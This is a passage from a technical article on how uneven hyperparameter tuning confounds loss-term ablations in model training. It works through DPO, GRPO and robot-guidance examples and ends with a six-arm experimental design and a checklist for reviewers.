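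| Active parameters | Untuned gap | Tuned gap | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The surviving share doubled partly because the untuned gap shrank, which Xin attributes to the shared setting being less poorly suited to the larger models. If the untuned gap had stayed at 0.035, the share would have risen only to 15%. The increase in the tuned gap, from 0.0036 to 0.0051, is better evidence that the modified version helps larger models more.

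Xin ran only one seed per setting at the two larger sizes, and three of the four fitted optima for those sizes are outside the range Xin tested. The largest model is also far smaller than those developers fine-tune. Xin's results don't support extending the trend to models with billions of parameters.

Transferring settings from small models would have distorted the comparison. Xin used the two smaller models to predict the best product for the largest model, and the predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Using the predicted values raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte for constant decay and 0.0020 for the modified version.

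If both versions had used the predicted settings, these errors would have partly canceled, and the gap would have been 0.0045 instead of 0.0051. The gap would have been 0.0065 if only constant decay had used them, and 0.0031 if only the modified version had. So if a researcher tunes one version on the target model and transfers settings for the other, the choice of which version to tune could change the gap by about a factor of two.

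### A robot ablation that reports both designs

Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PreferenceFlow*, removed loss terms and published the results both with and without an adjustment for step size. They trained a small model to recognize which robot actions people prefer, using moments when a person had taken over from the robot. This preference model then guided a robot controller whose own parameters stayed frozen. The controller builds each action over several steps, and at each step it adds a correction proportional to:

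guidance weight · gradient of the preference score

The preference model's loss has three terms. A ranking term trains the model to score the person's action above the robot's. A gradient-cap term penalizes gradients above a set size on the same data. A zero-gradient term penalizes any gradient near actions from expert demonstrations, where the robot presumably needs no correction.

The gradient-cap and zero-gradient terms both keep gradients small, so removing either one makes the corrections larger at the same guidance weight. This is nearly a pure case of the step-size confound, although the steps here build a robot's action rather than update a model's parameters.

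The researchers tested each version 50 times on each of four tasks, such as inserting a USB connector. They first used the full version's guidance weight for every version, then lowered the weight for each reduced version until the robot ran stably:

| Version | Success at the shared weight | Success at the adjusted weight | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 90.5% | 90.5% | |
| Without the gradient cap | 15.0% | 81.0% | 13% |
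| Without the zero-gradient term | 5.0% | 74.5% | 19% |
| Ranking term only | unstable | 69.0% | |

Removing the gradient cap lowers success by 75.5 points at the shared weight, but by only 9.5 points after the weight is retuned. Most of the original drop came from corrections that were too large, which retuning the weight could fix.

The remaining 9.5 points are probably not due to chance. With 200 trials per version, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, assuming independent trials. A remaining effect is also plausible because lowering the guidance weight shrinks every correction by the same factor, including the useful ones, while the deleted terms shrink corrections mainly where they are excessive or unnecessary.

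Tang and colleagues lowered the weight until the robot was stable but did not search for the weight that gave the highest success rate. Such a search might have raised the 81% success rate, so the gap after tuning could be smaller than 9.5 points. The version with only the ranking term matched the unguided robot's 69% success rate, but its weight may have been so low that the guidance had almost no effect.

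Deleting the zero-gradient term also removed the expert demonstrations from the preference model's training. The remaining 16-point gap therefore combines the effects of the term and the data, and adjusting the guidance weight cannot separate them.

### Earlier cases in optimizers and multi-task learning

Machine-learning researchers have known for years that uneven tuning can produce apparent gains. *Learning Rate Matters* recounts a case involving the LSTM, an older type of neural network for text. Two published improvements on the LSTM came from more careful tuning, and the standard version performed best when all versions were tuned with equal care.

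Choi and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that optimizer rankings changed when they tuned every hyperparameter, including some that earlier comparisons had left at default values.

Multi-task learning is a closer parallel to loss-term ablations, because each task contributes a term to the loss. The gradients of different tasks often conflict, so researchers developed methods that adjust them at every update. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) describes the later finding that training on a plain average of the task losses often performs as well as these methods. The plain average also needs much less memory, because it doesn't require storing a separate gradient for each task.

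The coefficients on the terms can still matter. Royer and colleagues trained vision models on pairs of tasks or image types and varied the two coefficients while keeping their sum at 1. Equal coefficients were rarely best, even when the goal was the lowest average loss across both tasks. Tuning mattered most when the tasks or image types were very unequal.

Coefficients that worked well on a small model usually worked well on larger models of the same family. The evidence for tuning on a small model and reusing the settings on a larger one is weaker for DPO, whose best settings often differ between model sizes.

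However, Royer and colleagues' own comparison between one loss term and two favors the models trained on a single dataset. They tuned the learning rate and other settings for those models, then reused the same settings for models trained on two datasets. This bias can't explain the gains from joint training, but unsuitable settings may explain the cases where joint training did worse.

The benefit of the second term also tended to grow with model size. For photographs paired with sketches, joint training did worse than separate training on smaller models and better on larger ones. Researchers who ran the ablation only on a small model would have had reason to drop a term that helped a large one.

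### How far these results generalize

These cases make it reasonable to suspect tuning whenever a gap was measured at one shared setting. The share of a gap that survives retuning depends heavily on that setting, so these cases can't be used to estimate how much of the gap in another ablation is real, for example by assuming that a tenth of it is.

Most of the evidence also compares whole methods. The LoRA and Muon studies kept the same loss and changed how strongly the model responded to a given setting, a difference that tuning can remove. Deleting a loss term also changes what the model learns from the data, and no learning rate can restore information that only the deleted term supplied. The effects of loss terms might therefore remain after tuning more often. The ORPO, ASFT and robot results are consistent with this but too few to establish it.

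Published retuning results may not be typical. A researcher who retunes a popular method may be more likely to write up the result if the method's advantage disappears, because that is surprising, than if the advantage holds, which mostly confirms what people already believed. The published results would then make tuning look more important than it is.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because developers who propose a new term have a reason to publish the comparison in which it helps. But researchers who re-evaluate methods choose which ones to test, and they may choose those whose gains already look doubtful. Retuning a random sample of published ablations would give a better estimate of how much of the reported gains remains.

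A near-zero gap after tuning doesn't prove that two variants are equal. In the Gemma comparison, PiSSA led by 0.2 points, with standard deviations of about 0.8 points over three runs. The standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, so the data are compatible with a one-point advantage for either method.

A gap that is small on one model can be much wider on a larger one. Pairwise losses had an advantage of 0.5 points on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 5.1 points on the 8-billion-parameter one, and Muon's modified weight decay also helped more as models grew. If a tuned ablation on a small model shows no effect, a developer still has reason to test the term on the full-size model before removing it.

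## Designing and judging an ablation of the chosen or rejected term in preference training

DPO raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Removing the term that lowers rejected responses and retraining with the same settings can't show whether that term helps, because the removal also changes the step size, the weight on each pair and how far the model moves. An experiment with six arms (groups of runs that share one design) can separate most of these effects.

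### The six arms

| Arm | How to run it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | Train with DPO at its tuned settings | The baseline |
| Chosen-only | Delete the rejected half and change nothing else | What the deletion does in this recipe |
| Rejected-only | Delete the chosen half and change nothing else | Whether lowering rejected responses is enough by itself |
| Rescaled full loss | Keep both halves but make the steps longer or shorter | How much step size alone changes the score |
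| Chosen-only, matched | Rescale each step to the length of the full-loss step | Whether the gap remains at equal step length |
| Chosen-only, retuned | Search for this loss's own best settings | Whether other settings can replace the rejected half |

Published ablations rarely include a run with the full loss rescaled. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so any change in the score must come from optimization. Under SGD, the constant should be the ratio of the two update norms. If the chosen-only steps are on average 1.6 times as long as the full-loss steps, the researcher multiplies the full loss by 1.6. Under Adam this multiplication mostly cancels, so the researcher should multiply the learning rate instead. A short Adam run with the loss itself multiplied can check that it cancels. If the score changes by more than the noise between seeds, the updates probably depend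 on the loss scale through clipping, epsilon or an L2 penalty.

Suppose training with the full loss gives a win rate of 60% and training with the chosen-only loss gives 54%. If the full-loss win rate drops to 55% when the steps are 1.6 times as long, step length could explain most of the gap. If it stays at 60%, longer steps don't hurt full-loss training, but they might still hurt chosen-only training, whose steps point in a different direction. The chosen-only arm with matched step length tests that possibility.

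The six arms can share learning-rate sweeps. Under Adam, the sweep of the full loss also provides the rescaled runs, and the sweep of the chosen-only loss includes its fixed-settings run and starts its retuning. Testing four learning rates for each of the three losses, plus one matched run, takes 13 runs. Repeating the best full-loss and chosen-only settings with five new seeds each adds 10 more.

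### Keeping the weight live or freezing it

The weight on each pair, beta · sigmoid(−beta · margin), depends on the rejected response through the margin. The researcher has to decide what happens to this weight when the rejected half is gone:

- **Live:** The training program keeps calculating the weight from the full margin. The model no longer learns to avoid rejected responses, but they still influence how much each chosen response counts.
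- **Frozen:** Every pair keeps its starting weight of beta/2. The chosen-only arm becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the rejected responses have no influence at all.

An ablation with a live weight tests whether lowering the probability of rejected responses helps. One with a frozen weight tests whether rejected responses are worth collecting, but it differs from standard DPO in both the weighting and the missing rejected term. Freezing the weight in the full loss as well would make the comparison cleaner, but that turns the full loss into unlikelihood training, which produced garbled text in experiments by Rafailov and colleagues.

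With a live weight, the program must treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, widening the margin lowers the loss by shrinking the weight, which brings back the deleted push. If the chosen response has a log probability of −200 and beta is 0.1, this unintended push on the margin starts with a coefficient of 0.5, ten times the intended 0.05 on the chosen term.

The rejected-only arm has a different problem. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.8, each of its steps lowers the rejected log probability by 100 units but widens the margin by only 20, so the live weight shrinks slowly while both responses become much less likely.

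An alternative is the weight from Negative Preference Optimization, a method for making a model forget selected responses. This weight depends only on the rejected response. As *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, the penalty becomes small once that response is less likely than under the reference model. In the example, the quantity that controls the weight changes five times as fast as under DPO, which should limit the damage.

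### What to log

Final scores can't distinguish the explanations, so each run should also record:

- the gradient norm of each half, averaged over the batch, and the cosine between the two;
- the update norm after the optimizer has acted, and how often clipping occurred;
- the average weight and how much it varies between pairs;
- the log probabilities of chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs, relative to the reference model;
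- the KL divergence on held-out prompts, and the average response length;
- the score for every learning rate and seed, including failed runs.

Computing the gradients separately takes longer, but a sample of preference pairs is enough. Wang and colleagues used 500 at each saved checkpoint. The held-out log probabilities show whether the deletion had the intended effect. If rejected responses become less likely in the chosen-only arm too, the experiment compares how much each arm lowers their probability.

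### What each pattern of results permits

In this table, the gap is the full loss's score minus the chosen-only score. "Equal KL" means comparing the two frontiers where they overlap.

| Shared settings | Matched update norm | Both retuned | Equal KL | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | No gap | No gap | No gap | The rejected half helped by changing the step length, and a different learning rate can replace it |
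| Gap | Gap | No gap | No gap | Step length doesn't explain the gap, but some combination of other settings can replace the rejected half |
| Gap | Either | No gap | Gap | The chosen-only loss can match the best score, but it has to move further from the reference model |
| Gap | Gap | Gap | No gap | The rejected half lets training reach a useful KL that the chosen-only loss did not reach |
| Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Lowering rejected responses helps in ways that step size, tuning and displacement don't explain |
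| No gap | Either | Gap | Gap | The shared settings suited the chosen-only loss and hid a real benefit |
| No gap | No gap | No gap | No gap | The experiment found no benefit from the rejected half |

In the third row's case, a developer who only wants the highest score could drop the rejected term, but one worried about forgetting should keep it. "No gap" should mean that the confidence interval rules out any difference large enough to matter.

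If the rejected-only arm matches the full loss after retuning, the chosen term is unnecessary on that task. If it collapses at every learning rate, lowering the probability of rejected responses is harmful by itself, but it may still help when combined with the chosen term.

### When the "rejected term" does something else

A reader first has to check what the deleted term did. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, proposed a preference loss with three parts. A margin term separates the chosen response from the rejected one, and an anchor, −0.1 · log p(chosen), raises the chosen response's probability. The third part, a stabilizer, applies to each token of the rejected response:

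stabilizer = 0.1 · softplus(−log p(token) − 1.25)^2.5

The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large x. The stabilizer therefore penalizes very low probabilities, which raises the probability of unlikely rejected tokens. The ablation labeled "without rejected term" removes this stabilizer but keeps the margin term, which lowers the probability of rejected responses. The ablation therefore doesn't test whether lowering that probability helps.

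Afanasyev and Iov ran the ablation on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with all other hyperparameters fixed. They trained for one epoch with AdamW at a learning rate of 5e-7, without clipping, and fixed the random seed at zero. They also varied the stabilizer's exponent. An AI judge scores both tests:

| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss, exponent 2.5 | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the anchor | 5.21 | 11.1 |
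| Without the stabilizer | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Exponent 1.0 | 5.70 | 12.2 |
| Exponent 1.5 | 5.86 | 12.2 |
| Exponent 2.0 | 5.76 | 11.2 |
| Exponent 3.0 | 5.66 | 12.7 |

The evidence for the stabilizer is weak. Its benefit appears only at the default exponent, and with one seed that could easily be luck. The other four exponents average 5.75 on MT-Bench and 12.1 on Arena-Hard, almost exactly the scores without a stabilizer. Each Arena-Hard score also has an uncertainty of about 1 point.

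The evidence for the anchor is stronger, because removing it caused the largest drop on both tests. A simple change in step size is unlikely to be the reason, since AdamW without clipping cancels a constant change in gradient scale. The anchor is also small at first. When the margin is 0, the margin term pushes the chosen response up with a coefficient of about 1.19, and the anchor adds only 0.1.

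The margin term switches off once a pair's margin reaches 1.5, leaving only the anchor to raise the chosen response's probability. The anchor may have helped by protecting that probability, as Afanasyev and Iov argue, or by continuing training after the margin term had stopped. Running the version without the anchor at several learning rates and hard margins, then comparing it with the full loss at equal KL, would help distinguish these explanations.

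### Removing half of DPO partway through training

Wang and colleagues ran experiments much closer to the arms above. They let the weight keep updating during training but treated it as a constant in the gradient, and they removed one term of the DPO loss at a time. In one experiment, they removed the rejected term from the start and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to step 3,000 and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to step 120. In the other, they resumed from DPO checkpoints at steps 6,000 and 180, respectively, and removed the chosen term.

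They did not rescale the remaining half, and they kept all other training settings the same. Both deletions lowered the win rate. This supports the claim that each half was useful at that stage of that recipe, even though it was pushing the model away from its eventual answers. The result leaves open whether a different learning rate would have restored the win rate.

The training used AdamW, which compensates less for a change in gradient scale when a term is deleted late in training. Adam takes about 1,000 updates to adjust, and the Qwen3 run had only about 65 left. If the deletion made the gradient 3.2 times as long, as in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.95, Adam's steps for a parameter with a steady gradient would rise to about 2.7 times the learning rate.

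These figures assume no clipping and a run that keeps Adam's averages from the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues report that the two halves had gradient norms of the same order of magnitude, but the change in step length also depends on the angle between the two gradients. A run with matched update norms would be the most informative addition.

Wang and colleagues then used the changing roles of the two halves to design a new method, controlled DPO:

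loss = 2(1 − λ) · chosen loss + 2λ · rejected loss

Here λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, and standard DPO corresponds to λ = 0.5. They chose the timing using held-out data, then measured how often an AI judge preferred each model to its supervised starting point:

| Model | Standard DPO | Controlled DPO, schedules not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 72.1% | 83.6% to 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 69.5% to 77.5% |

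The results are averages over three seeds, and even the schedules that Wang and colleagues didn't select beat DPO, so a lucky choice of schedule can't explain the improvement, but an untuned baseline might. They searched over schedules but list only one learning rate for each model. For Qwen3 it was 5e-5, more than ten times the highest starting rate in Mahadik and colleagues' DPO search on the same model family. The batch sizes may differ, so 5e-5 isn't necessarily too high, but a learning-rate sweep for standard DPO would show how much of the gain remains. The win rates also aren't adjusted for length.

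Controlled DPO keeps the sum of the coefficients at 2, but the gradient norm still changes as λ rises. Adam corrects for this only after a delay, so the effective step size also changes during training. To isolate the effect of changing the mix of chosen and rejected terms, a researcher could record the update norm at each step of a controlled run and train standard DPO with the same norms.

Once λ reaches 1, the model trains on the rejected half alone. The schedule selected for Llama reaches that point at step 60, and two epochs should take about 490 updates. Unless the selected checkpoint came early, most of its training consisted of lowering the probability of rejected responses, after a short period of learning from chosen ones. But an earlier version of the paper reports that on Pythia, two of three schedules lost much of their performance after training switched to the rejected half.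 Training on the rejected half alone can apparently work for a while, but not indefinitely.

### Weakening penalties in reinforcement learning

A similar question arises in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model generates several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. In GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, each answer's weight in the update depends on how its reward compares with the average for all the answers to that problem.

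Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, removed or weakened the penalties on incorrect answers. Their own method, NTHR, weakens the penalty only on tokens that the model represents similarly to parts of correct answers, since penalizing those tokens can make correct answers less likely too. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model at a learning rate of 1e-6 and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests:

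| Treatment of incorrect answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full penalties (GRPO) | 41.1% |
| No penalties | 39.8% |
| All penalties weakened | 40.0% |
| Selected penalties weakened (NTHR) | 41.9% |

These differences are too small to rank the four versions. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the average by about 0.67 points. That equals half of the drop when Deng and colleagues removed all penalties, and most of NTHR's lead over GRPO. Changing only the formula for how much to weaken the selected penalties produced averages from 40.6% to 42.7%.

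In Deng and colleagues' main results, NTHR beat GRPO in all five combinations of model and training data, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. This consistency is moderate evidence that selective weakening helps under these settings. They used the same hyperparameters for both methods, so the comparison doesn't show whether GRPO could catch up with its own hyperparameter search.

Deng and colleagues also ran a control that other ablations could copy. For each incorrect answer, they removed the penalty from as many randomly chosen tokens as NTHR had selected. After one update, this raised the likelihood of correct answers only modestly, while removing the penalties from NTHR's tokens raised it much more. The number of removed penalties therefore can't explain the difference, although the gradient norms could still have differed. They report this control only for likelihood. Running it for full training would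 show whether the choice of tokens also affects accuracy.

*GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, weakens all penalties in a group when few of the group's sampled actions match the demonstrated one, because an action that differs from the demonstration may also be correct. This too changes both the size and the composition of the gradient, so the same random control would be useful.

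Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went further and trained on only correct or only incorrect answers. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model had these results on the MATH test:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
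| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |

Training on incorrect answers alone produced almost all of GRPO's improvement at one attempt, so lowering their probability was clearly useful here. It is less certain that this training also better preserves the variety of the model's answers. The Pass@256 score is identical to the untrained model's, which could mean that these updates preserve variety or that they changed the model less.

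Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 1e-6 for all runs and note that the one-sided runs trained on fewer answers per batch. The incorrect-only run also has fewer answers to train on as the model improves. Comparing Pass@256 at equal KL would test the second explanation.

They also combined the two losses, multiplying the loss on correct answers by 0.1, which gave 76.6% at one attempt and 96.7% at 256. In their main results, they compare this version with GRPO and PPO, another standard algorithm, but not with the same loss at a coefficient of 1. The improvement could therefore come from differences between the algorithms as well as from the coefficient.

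*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that training on only correct or only incorrect answers often fails. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model learned to guess without reasoning when trained on only correct answers, and eventually produced garbled text when trained on only incorrect ones. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also got worse with either kind alone. The math-specialized Qwen2.5 model improved with either kind, but less than with both. Zhu and colleagues' result may therefore depend on a starting model that is already strong in mathematics.

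All of these runs used AdamW with a constant learning rate of 1e-6 and no KL penalty. A collapse at one learning rate doesn't show that the method fails at all rates, so both one-sided losses need at least a short learning-rate sweep.

Tang and colleagues also ran something very close to the rescaled-full-loss control, multiplying the pushes on correct and incorrect answers by different factors. Doubling the push on correct answers gave similar training curves to halving the push on incorrect ones. The second loss is exactly half the first, so the two runs should be nearly the same under AdamW. The similar curves confirm that overall scale had little effect in this setup and that the ratio between the two pushes mattered. They can't rule out differences in step size between runs with different ratios, because those runs also differ in gradient noise and in how the two pushes cancel.

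### A checklist for reviewers

1. What exactly did the researchers delete, and does another term still lower the probability of rejected responses?
2. Does the weight on each pair still depend on the rejected response, and does the code treat it as a constant in the gradient?
3. Which optimizer, clipping threshold and weight decay did they use, and could a change in gradient scale affect the steps?
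4. For which loss did they originally tune the learning rate, beta and training length?
5. Did they try at least half and double the learning rate for every variant, with the best value inside the range?
6. Did they report update norms, KL divergence and response length for each variant?
7. Does changing the full loss's step size alone alter the score by as much as the deletion did?
8. Did every variant get the same number of trials, with new seeds and separate test data for the final comparison?
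9. Is the gap larger than the variation between seeds and than the effect of one or two test problems?
10. Does the conclusion go beyond the settings at which the researchers measured the gap?
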